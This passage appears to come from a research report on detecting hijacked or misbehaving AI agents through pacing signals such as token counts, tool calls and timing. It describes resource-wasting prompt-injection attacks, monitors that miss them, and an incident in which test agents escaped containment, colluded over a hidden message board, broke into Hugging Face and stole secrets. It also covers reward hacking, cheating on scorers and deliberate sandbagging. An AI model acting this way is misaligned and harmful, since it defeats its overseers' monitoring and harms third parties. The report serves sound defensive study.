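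Timing-based detectors can also raise many false alarms. Zavrak cites a study of temporal attack patterns whose detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, flagged 66.7% of benign data.

Zavrak's own comparison gives a cleaner estimate of what content adds, because it used the same type of classifier and the same unfamiliar test tasks. Replacing tool-call metadata with the content of arguments and results raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.917. A different classifier reached 0.975 on the content. The metadata did not include latency, so the gap may be smaller for a monitor that also has timestamps. The content scores may also be somewhat inflated. Every attacked session came from one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a classifier that reads text could learn to recognize that model's style.

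The full-text detector in the table largely detected attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. Five fixed phrases from the attacks appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the harmless ones, but they also appear in 94.7% of the runs where the attack failed. After training on AgentDrift, the detector was of no use on AgentDojo.

AlignmentCheck did better there because it compares what an agent does with what the user asked for, which neither a phrase list nor a call count can do. But at a 2% attack rate, most of its alerts would still be false alarms. Its precision on AgentDojo would be about 10% with an open model as the judge and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision would be only 5.4%, the same as that of the ten features.

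### Attacks that work by changing pace

Some attacks are meant to waste an agent's time and its operator's money. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OVERTHINK*, describe planted text that makes a model reason many times longer than it needs to, while its answer usually stays as good as before. A monitor that checks answers would therefore see little wrong, but the number of reasoning tokens changes a lot:

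| Model or agent | Task | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General factual questions | 570 | 7,150 | 13× |
| o1 | Questions about a short passage | 160 | 7,440 | 46× |
| GPT-5 | General factual questions | 560 | 15,500 | 27.7× |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 | Coding | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7× |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Coding | 186 | 795 | 4.3× |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Coding | 225 | 622 | 2.8× |

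(The GPT-5 and coding rows give the largest increase for each. In a smaller test with a different version of the attack, o1's reasoning grew 14.6 times.)

Newer models did not resist the attack better. On the general factual questions, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the increase over a model's normal level matters more for detection than the total, and that increase was not necessarily larger for Claude Fable 5.

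Deliberation length is the obvious thing to monitor here. Kumar and colleagues tried three guardrails that screen text for prompt injection, and none flagged the attack. A count of reasoning tokens would show the attack even when the provider hides the reasoning, if the log lists those tokens separately.

How easily token counts reveal a hijack depends on the agent. The increases for o1 and OpenCode are large enough to stand out from most ordinary work, but the Codex increase is not, at least in reasoning tokens. In the TraceLab logs, one Codex step in a hundred produces more than about 3,500 output tokens, so even if all 795 reasoning tokens fell in a single step, that step would look ordinary. To notice the increase, the operator would need a baseline for similar coding tasks. Total output might also help, since it rose from 2,657 tokens to 9,929, partly because the attacked agents wrote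 extra files.

A hard question can also cause long deliberation. One way to check is to run the request again without the suspect page or file. If the reasoning drops from 7,000 tokens to 500 and the answer stays the same, the page or file probably caused the extra reasoning.

The largest effects come from malicious tools. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a tool server that leads an agent through a chain of long, needless calls before returning the real result. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase across six models and two sets of tasks was about 66 times. Agents completed 76% to 96% of tasks while showing the effect, compared with 84% to 100% normally.

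Monitors that judged the agent's behaviour or the safety of the whole trace flagged fewer than 3% of these runs. Limits on tokens or calls reduced the cost but did not identify the attack, because agents tended to use all that the limit allowed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that future defences should use baselines of normal behaviour.

Such a baseline should include tokens as well as calls. Zhou and colleagues adapted an older attack for comparison and gave it six tool calls to match their own. Six calls would not stand out in TraceLab, where a tenth of ordinary requests have 30 or more calls. But 57,255 tokens over six calls is about 9,500 per call, far more than the 184 tokens the median Codex step produces.

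The attack roughly halved the speed of harmless work on the same servers, so a monitor that measures latency in seconds might flag several healthy agents, whereas a token count would single out the one under attack.

These results come from a simulator with tasks that needed only one tool. A long coding session already uses many thousands of tokens, so the same attack would probably multiply its total by far less than 658.

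*OverServe* (2026) describes two less extreme runs in which an agent made 42 tool calls, 38 of them status checks, for an 8.4-fold amplification. In TraceLab, 42 calls would put a request in the busiest 10% but not the busiest 1%. Healthy agents also check repeatedly on slow builds, so the operator would have to find out whether the agent had a good reason to wait.

### Timing as a sign of a swapped model

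An attacker or a dishonest supplier might instead replace the model behind an agent. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether resold access to commercial models provides the models advertised. Since models generate text at different speeds, the gaps between tokens could reveal a swap.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier using only the sizes, directions and times of encrypted packets identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced a response. Guessing would give 10%. This result doesn't rest on timing alone, but the paper also cites earlier work by Alhazbi in which the gaps between tokens formed a signature for each model.

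Pouryousef and colleagues worked in favourable conditions. They used fairly small open models on their own server and gave the classifier labelled examples of all ten. In a commercial service, load changes the gaps from minute to minute, and the substitute may be a model the operator has never measured.

Averaging over many steps helps with the first problem. The median speeds in TraceLab were 46.8 tokens a second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, a difference of 12.9. Suppose that speed varies from step to step with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 25, a little over half the Claude figure. For the difference $d$ to equal three standard errors of the average, the operator needs

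$$n = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{3 \times 25}{12.9}\right)^2 \approx 34$$

steps. The real number is probably higher, because a busy server slows many steps in a row, and two models with more similar speeds would take much longer to separate.

The gaps can also change without a change of model. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) distinguished two queries to the same model with 94.7% accuracy using only packet times. Some services produce easy text faster than hard text, so an agent that moves from routine edits to a difficult bug could seem to have switched models. To test for a swap, the operator should therefore send the same questions each time and compare the timing of the answers.

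An operator who is going to send test questions anyway may do better to look at the text of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this with 200 requests for less than $0.16. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a cheaper model answered 10% of the requests, *API-TAIL* detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. A change in average speed would be hard to notice with so few substituted answers.

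Packet traffic can also reveal what kind of task agents are doing. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded the traffic of agent teams doing ten kinds of work, such as bug fixing, bargaining and contract analysis, and a classifier identified the kind with up to 90.7% accuracy. All the agents used the same model, so the differences came from the work rather than the model's speed. This suggests that replacing an agent's whole task with a different kind of work could make a hijack visible in its traffic, although the study included no hijacks.

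### Radio emissions from the agent's computer

All of these methods assume that the timing record is accurate, but an attacker who controls the agent's computer may be able to change it. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two radio receivers, placed about 2 centimetres from the computer's case, instead of the computer's own logs. Computation, memory access and file transfers produce weak radio signals, so a task such as a database query has a pattern of bursts and pauses that the receivers can pick up.

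The detector divides each recording, typically 20 seconds long, into overlapping half-second windows. A classifier labels each window as background, normal work or an attack, and the combined labels determine whether the detector raises an alarm. The windows are short so that the detector can catch a brief attack inside a longer task, which an average over the whole recording would hide.

On 11,800 recordings, the detector had an AUROC of 0.9945 and caught every attack with a false-positive rate of 1.16%. At a 2% attack rate, about 64% of its alarms would be real, a far higher share than with the ten features on AgentDrift. But Gan and colleagues later found that one of their two radio frequencies partly reflected how the processor adjusts its own speed, so it was an unreliable measure of the work itself.

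After the researchers chose new frequencies based on measurements and collected new data, the detector caught 90.3% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of the background recordings. The new data contained attacks and idle periods but none of the ordinary tasks from the first experiment, so the false-positive rate during normal work is unknown. It's also unclear how well the method would work on another computer without recalibration.

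Gan and colleagues found that detectors trained only on normal work to flag anything unusual did little better than chance, a result that matters for pacing monitors generally. Normal tasks were so varied that many attacks fell within their range. Pathak and colleagues had more success with this approach, but their labels were based partly on repeated calls.

### Which hijacks change an agent's pace?

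| Type of hijack | Likely change in pace | Best pacing measure |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that prolongs the work | Usually large | Tokens and tool calls per request |
| Planted text that prolongs reasoning | Large for some models, slight for others | Reasoning tokens, compared with similar tasks |
| Replacement of the whole task | Depends on how different the new task is | Tool calls, tokens and the split between model and tool time |
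| A side task of a few calls | Small | Tool calls, compared with similar tasks |
| A swapped model | Small in each step, but lasting | Tokens per second over many steps |
| A changed address, file path or tool result | Often none | None |

Whether pacing can reveal a hijack is least certain when the attacker replaces the agent's whole task. The surface-feature classifier in *AgentDrift* caught most full hijacks, but its features included more than pace. The attacker's task could also need about as many calls as the real one.

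Content detectors also often miss the hijacks in the last row. In one of Zavrak's test runs, the content classifier caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's input and its output, but only 37% of the 57 that changed the input alone. An operator may do better against these with a fixed rule, such as a list of approved recipients, or with a decoy tool that no legitimate task would use.

Pacing is therefore most useful for detecting attacks that mainly waste money and computing time, and least useful for detecting a theft that takes a single call.

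## What did activity rates show in real incidents?

Tests on recorded sessions show whether a detector can identify a bad session, but in a real incident someone also has to decide what an alarm means and whether to stop the agents. In one of the best-documented incidents, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider directed the agents, so this was a goal change rather than a hijack.

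The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a known flaw in a program, which the agent must use to capture secret data. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software through the same package server, and they used it to post messages to one another.

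Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. The researchers conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

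### The alerts

OpenAI's monitoring raised two alarms about the agents before the break-in, and another six days after it had ended.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What set it off | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert at OpenAI | Number and range of machines contacted | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Package server failure at OpenAI, then an alert | Volume | Staff found and repaired a compromise, and tests resumed on 7 July |
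| 11–13 July | Several security signals at Hugging Face | Not public | Staff cut off access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Alert at OpenAI about identity-related calls | Kind of call, possibly also volume | Staff stopped the runs |

A port sweep tries to contact many machines in quick succession to see which ones respond. Detecting one is close to measuring pace, because the usual sign is the number of machines somebody contacts in a short time. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

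OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but the agent's task may explain them. A port sweep by an agent that processes invoices would be strong evidence of compromise, because an uncompromised one would almost never do it. An agent in a hacking test might well scan a network as part of its assigned task, so a scan would be much weaker evidence.

The agents kept using the package server heavily until it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the failure and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had administrator-level control. The high volume led to the discovery of a real compromise, but only because it exceeded the server's capacity, which nobody had chosen with misuse in mind.

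OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the server's maker. These steps dealt with the flaw but not with the agents' habit of working together. Responders had noticed the message board eight days earlier, but those leading the incident response did not grasp its significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

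The alert of 19 July concerned unusual calls to systems that manage accounts and permissions. OpenAI doesn't say whether the calls were unusually frequent or of an unusual kind. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine outside their container. An alert ten minutes earlier would have made little difference unless people had also responded faster.

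This alert did not show a link to Hugging Face, which had disclosed the break-in three days earlier without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

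### How fast was the attack?

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its investigation and published a timeline. The IT company noze gives the daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Day | Actions | Actions per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28 UTC) | 3,779 | 176 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment, setting up communications |
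| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July (to 14:14 UTC) | 1,130 | 79 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

The busiest day had almost seven times as many actions as the quietest. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* by Dubach notes that the attackers did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. Monitors on those systems would therefore have had to compare the peak with normal traffic rather than with the attack's quiet first days.

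Against normal traffic, even the peak was modest. The average coding session in the TraceLab logs makes about 150 tool calls per hour of working time, so 320 actions an hour is roughly the pace of two healthy coding agents. That is about five a minute, which would be hard to see in the traffic of a large public service. (Daily counts can hide short bursts, and an "action" in Hugging Face's reconstruction isn't exactly the same thing as a tool call.)

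According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 agents took part in the attack. That is an average of only 25 recovered actions each, about the number of tool calls in a median coding session. The average is a poor guide to any particular agent's activity, since one agent was responsible for the main chain of break-ins and many others did most of their work on OpenAI's side, where Hugging Face couldn't see it. Still, a limit on actions per agent would probably not have stopped many of them.

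A script that the agents left on compromised machines produced a more regular signal by checking for new commands every five seconds. Over a full day, it would make 17,280 checks on each machine, nearly as many as the total number of actions Hugging Face recovered. Network defenders have long looked for this kind of regular check-in, called beaconing. But the script fetched its commands from a public dataset on Hugging Face, and the beacon detector MORTON first discards traffic to well-known servers, so it could easily have discarded this signal.

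### The message board by the hour

Activity was far higher on OpenAI's side. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. That is about 58 per agent over five days, or one every two hours, which seems low.

Counting writes to the server would produce very different results. The agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the board had about 1.2 million entries when OpenAI copied it, about 17 times the number of messages and files. The same part of the server held nearly 19 million other entries. From a small sample, Wijk and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of these came from ordinary use of the package server. Most of the rest seemed to involve cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

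If that estimate is about right, improper use outnumbered ordinary use by roughly 20 to 1, and a baseline for the server should have revealed it, provided the baseline period was free of improper use. Agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, and by May they were leaving one another messages. An operator who used June as the baseline would have counted much of the improper use as normal.

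Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages, so the hourly rate had fallen from about 400 to 255 even as more agents joined. The rate rose again later and peaked on 11 July. Activity against Hugging Face increased sharply around noon that day, and by 16:00 UTC the attack accounted for most of the traffic on the board.

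This curve partly reflects how many agents were running. OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which would have raised the total even if every agent had stuck to its task. Then, around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face recovered only half as many actions that day as the day before, and the drop in the number of agents is a likely reason. An operator would have had to divide the total by the number of agents running, and would still not have known what the agents were doing.

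The agents' timing relative to one another may be a better clue. Isolated agents with separate tasks should speed up and slow down independently. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one discovery. If their tool use also changed at the same time, that would have suggested they were communicating, much as two network connections that repeatedly pause at the same time are probably linked.

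Nobody has reported testing this on the logs, and shared infrastructure can also make agents change pace together. For example, their containers reset in waves, and the mass stop on 12 July affected hundreds of agents at once. In a smaller case, seven agents stopped within five minutes on the evening of 9 July, when the next-highest count for any five minutes in the surrounding 16 hours was four. Right afterwards, another agent warned the others against an experiment that seemed to be crashing the agents that tried it. The experiment probably caused the cluster, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm this, and the counts alone are weak evidence.

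### Was any single agent unusually fast?

The public record can't settle this. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To fill the gap, the researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. They then spaced the steps between two such moments evenly:

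$$t_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Here $t_a$ and $t_b$ are the known times of steps $a$ and $b$, and $t_i$ is the estimated time of a step $i$ between them.

In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. That is accurate enough for an hourly chart but too coarse for measuring latency, since the median coding step in TraceLab takes only about five seconds of model time. The method also removes the variation that a study of pacing would need. If an agent takes ten steps in a minute, waits ten minutes for a tool and then takes ten more steps in a minute, a reconstruction from only the start and end times shows a steady pace of one step about every 36 seconds.

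The transcripts also lack a comparison group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but the roughly 1,300 transcripts came from searches for agents involved in the incident. Nobody has published the pace of the agents that never found the message board. OpenAI also withheld details of each agent's budget, so a high total could mean only that an agent had a large budget and ran for days.

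One agent, a coordinator whose name began with PHASEONE, does look unusual. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The average agent produced 58 messages and files, several times fewer, so the coordinator would probably have stood out in a count of messages by sender. That count might have been hard to get from the server's logs, though, because agents could post to the board without logging in. The coordinator may also have sent so many assignments because it ran for a long time rather than because it worked fast.

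OpenAI found that agents with higher reasoning-effort settings were more likely to use the board, but this comparison between settings doesn't show that any agent changed pace when it joined.

Even a perfect record of each agent's steps would have missed some activity. Several agents started background scripts that posted updates to the board. In one case, a script posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. Missing transcript may explain part of that gap. Even so, an agent can start a script with one tool call, and the script can make thousands of requests that never appear in the agent's action rate. To detect those requests, a defender would also have to measure traffic from the whole container.

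### What did Hugging Face detect?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of a break-in to a system in which language models sort through security data to separate real signals from noise. The correlation of several signals flagged the break-in. Hugging Face doesn't list these signals or say whether an unusual rate was among them, so this detection can't be counted as a success for monitoring an agent's pace.

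Correlation didn't catch the attack early either. In its summary of the later timeline, noze reports that several layers of security software produced signals, but that the system did not connect them or raise their severity as it should have during the attack. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were connected late. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on 13 July, about two and a half days after they entered its production systems.

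The day of the week may have mattered, because the people watching agents often slow down at weekends and the agents don't. The port-sweep alert, the server failure, the height of the attack and the alert of 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. This could be a coincidence, and OpenAI doesn't mention it. But Hugging Face says the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

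The number of actions also made the attack harder to understand. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's warning about "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The company needed its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened.

The failures might have been a better signal than the number of actions. A program that processes datasets should rarely have its requests refused, so a few hundred refusals in an hour would be strange even if five actions a minute were not. Denning's original intrusion-detection model flagged bursts of failed passwords for the same reason. Hugging Face has not published how many failures its systems normally see, so this is a guess.

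### Why early alarms did not prevent the break-in

The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and the server failure came a week before. OpenAI therefore had signals related to volume in plenty of time, but it misinterpreted them and responded poorly. Staff traced the sweep to its source but let the run continue, and after the server failed they repaired it and restarted the tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

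This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't said how many port sweeps and server failures in its research systems turned out to be harmless. The staff's decision on 27 June would look more reasonable if there were dozens a month, because stopping every run would have been very disruptive, than if there were only one or two.

Reading the agents' reasoning would probably have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The port sweep gave two weeks' warning, but an alert that quotes an agent planning to use stolen credentials is far harder to dismiss than one that reports a lot of network connections.

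### Espionage through Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests to its targets and tools, often several a second, a pace no human team could have sustained.

That speed would be a striking sign in an account supposedly used by a person typing commands, but it is less striking in one that runs Claude Code, because a machine always does the typing. The amount of parallel work might stand out, though. The model takes a median of about five seconds per step, so a single agent would rarely manage several actions a second unless it was running scripts or making many calls at once. A company with a hundred developers could easily reach that rate, but an individual customer usually wouldn't.

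The content of the requests was less useful than usual for detection because the attackers divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic said the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the pattern of activity mattered. It did not say whether the trigger was the rate of requests, their persistence over time or their content, so the case is encouraging but not clear evidence that pacing is a useful warning sign.

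### ROME and the firewall

The cause of the alarm is clearer for ROME, the coding agent that began mining cryptocurrency while researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were training it. The firewall reacted to the destination and type of the connections, flagging attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like mining.

Timing helped only later, when the team traced the alerts to ROME. An alarm based on the number of calls might never have gone off, because agents in training normally make huge numbers of calls. A firewall rule against forbidden traffic, by contrast, can catch a single connection.

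## Does an agent with a hidden or changed goal think longer or act more?

The firewall caught ROME by enforcing a rule. An agent that cheats on its task, lies about it or quietly does it badly may not break any rule a firewall can check. A defender might hope to notice a change in the agent's pace instead, but it isn't obvious whether the agent would speed up or slow down.

A model that cheats should often reason less, because copying a leaked answer takes less work than solving the problem. But a hidden goal can also add work, so an agent that looks for a way around an obstacle, runs a second project or keeps up a cover story should reason longer and make more tool calls.

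Both predictions can be right because their baselines differ. Cheating on a problem may take less work than solving it honestly but far more than an ordinary task.

### When cheating is a shortcut

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector for reward hacking based on the idea that cheating is easier than doing the work. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. The researchers wanted to catch models whose written reasoning looks honest, so they planted flaws that a model could exploit without mentioning them. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In others, the scorer accepted any negative number. Some models learned to write a plausible solution containing a mistake and then "correct" it to the leaked answer.

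The detector, TRACE, works as follows:

1. It takes the model's complete reasoning on one problem.
2. It cuts the reasoning off at several points, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through.
3. At each point it forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems it collects five answers.
4. It averages the reward that those answers earn.
5. It plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and takes the area under the curve.

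If $r(p)$ is the average reward when the model keeps a fraction $p$ of its reasoning, then

$$\text{TRACE score} = \int_0^1 r(p)\,dp$$

Here are two invented curves for the same problem. Each model wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the leaked answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
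| Model that works the answer out | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a first area of 0.25 × (0.3 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5), or about 0.93. The cheating model had the answer almost from the start, and most of its reasoning wasn't needed to reach it. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the same model's average before training, when the model presumably had not yet learned to cheat.

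A token count would be the same for both models. TRACE measures how early the reasoning becomes sufficient, as a share of its total length, so the raw length doesn't affect the score. In the experiments, the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way during training whether or not a model was learning to cheat, while the TRACE score rose only for models that were. The one exception was a coding test where the scorer accepted any program containing the word "else". The smallest model stopped reasoning altogether, so TRACE had no reasoning to truncate, but a count of reasoning tokens would have dropped to zero.

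Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with larger language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it was honest. They report that TRACE improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in coding. In a test on honest and cheating answers from a single model, TRACE's F1 in mathematics was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitors that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitors scored less than 0.1.

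An honest model can also get a high score if it keeps reasoning after it has found the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that reasoning models write far more than they need to reach their first correct answer. If the honest model in the table wrote another 1,000 tokens of needless checking, its curve would stay at 1.0 throughout the second half and its score would double to 0.66. Even without such padding, the end of a model's reasoning may contribute little to its answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the reasoning on school mathematics problems stopped helping the answer after about five steps out of six. Wang and colleagues suggest using questions that contain no loophole to adjust the threshold.

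Unlike a pacing monitor, TRACE needs the full text of the reasoning, a way to make the model answer early, and a way to score the result. The operator of a commercial agent may have none of these.

The shortcut also has to be short. In one variation, where the leaked answer was a small calculation such as 3×3+3 instead of 12, the models took longer to learn to use it and had to write the calculation out in their reasoning. An agent that must search a network for its leaked answer has much more to write out.

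### When lying is extra work

The idea that deception takes effort comes largely from research on people, who on average respond more slowly when they lie. A liar has to think of the truth, hold it back and say something else, while checking whether the listener believes it.

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in three models. They asked each model 210 multiple-choice questions many times, with an instruction to play a truth-teller, a liar or somebody who doesn't care what is true. They then compared the number of reasoning tokens:

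| Model | Lying, compared with telling the truth | Ignoring the truth, compared with telling it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.1× | 4.0× |

Gemma's figures cover only the answers for which it reasoned. It skipped reasoning for 28% of its truthful answers but only 6% of its lies, so it also reasoned more often when lying.

The last column suggests that lying explains only part of the extra reasoning. Morales and colleagues expected indifference to the truth to take the least reasoning, since there is nothing to hold back, but it took about as much as lying or more. The models used some of their reasoning to work out what the odd role required, or whether the instruction was a safety test. The instructions also told them to think carefully, which conflicts with being indifferent. An agent with its own goal would have no strange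 instruction to interpret, so it might need less reasoning to lie.

There is less evidence from models that nobody told to lie. Morales and colleagues cite Taylor and Bergen's *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2026), in which four models reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their own actions. This was an after-the-fact analysis, but the setting is closer to a hidden goal than role-play is.

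Merely leaving something out of an answer doesn't seem to require longer reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a hint had influenced a model's answer. In some of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer to the user. Across ten models, the reasoning in those cases was not longer than in cases where the answer also mentioned the hint (p = 1.0). About 6.5% of the influenced responses hit an output limit, and most of those had left the hint out of the answer, so the study could have missed a difference among the longest responses.

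There is even evidence that long reasoning goes with honesty. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis when correcting the mistake would cost a raise. They told the models to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before choosing. In general, the longer the models reasoned, the more often they recommended honesty. (People tend to do the opposite and become less honest with time to think.)

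This is consistent with the experiment with liars, because Yuan and colleagues set the length of the reasoning and measured honesty, while Morales and colleagues did the reverse. But an operator who sees a long stretch of reasoning in a log doesn't know which of the two effects it reflects. Extra thinking doesn't always help, either. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes questions that a model had declined to answer for lack of information. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the model reasoned for longer and made up grounds for an answer.

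### The message board and the hard tasks

The largest real case seems to favour the extra-work prediction. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in were more likely to use the message board if they had a higher reasoning-effort setting or a harder task. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

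There are at least three ways to read this, and they have different consequences for a monitor.

Long reasoning could be a symptom of a changed goal, if the agent reasons more because it has started planning a break-in, writing to other agents and covering its tracks. In that case, its pace should change when its goal does, and a change-point test could detect the shift.

Length could instead be an **opportunity**. An agent that works for longer has more chances to come across a way to cheat. If the chance at each step is $q$, the chance of straying within $n$ steps is

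$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of straying at each step, the chance that it strays at least once is about 10% in a run of 100 steps and 63% in a run of 1,000. Its pace needn't change when it strays. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives a small example in which three models played sequences of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often played several games before they first cheated, and then nearly always cheated again. Many of these runs would have looked honest if they had ended after two games.

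The extra length could instead come from a hard task, which makes an agent work longer and also gives it more reason to cheat. Honest agents slow down on hard tasks too. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers 1,000 agent runs on four sets of tasks. On three of the sets, failed runs took more steps than successful ones. On the fourth, the agents tended to give up early.

Task difficulty alone can make cheating runs much longer on average than honest ones. Suppose that 220 of 1,000 runs are on hard tasks and take 400 steps each, while the other 780 take 50 steps each, and that cheating adds no steps to either. If agents cheat on 30% of the hard tasks and 1% of the easy ones, the cheating runs will average 362 steps and the honest ones 108. A detector that flagged long runs would look useful across all 1,000 runs, but it could not distinguish cheating from honest runs on the hard tasks alone.

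OpenAI's figures fit the opportunity and hard-task readings best. OpenAI chose the effort settings before the runs began, so a high setting can't be a result of joining the board. The 93% points to difficulty. A training run from May shows how difficulty can lead to misbehavior. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files, which was impossible without internet access. It reasoned at length about how to do it anyway, and in the process tried to get internet access by attacking the package server.

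Straying may also make a run longer, since planning and posting messages both use tokens. Testing this would require comparing agents on the same unsolved task at the same effort setting and checking whether their pace changed once they found the board. Nobody has published that comparison. For now, a long run on a hard task is a good reason to watch an agent more closely, but it is weak evidence that the agent has already strayed.

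This also explains how cheating can be a shortcut and still take so long. If no model can solve a task, working on it honestly for longer won't lead to success. Breaking into another company's servers to look for the answer takes a huge amount of work, but it may have seemed easier to the agents than the task itself.

### Sabotage that takes no extra work

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can make an agent's reasoning longer or shorter. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini received a prompt that made success on a test seem dangerous to it. Asked for 385 + 898, it worked out the correct answer, 1,283, then wrote that it had to choose a wrong one and picked 1,265. That takes a sentence or two more than an honest answer. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) points out that reliably avoiding the right answer requires knowing it,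 while guessing does not.

But a model can also underperform with little computation. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B was told to underperform and did so by favouring certain answer positions, which takes no arithmetic. It chose option E or F 58% of the time, though its honest answers were spread almost evenly. The underperformance showed in the distribution of its answers, which a pacing monitor doesn't record.

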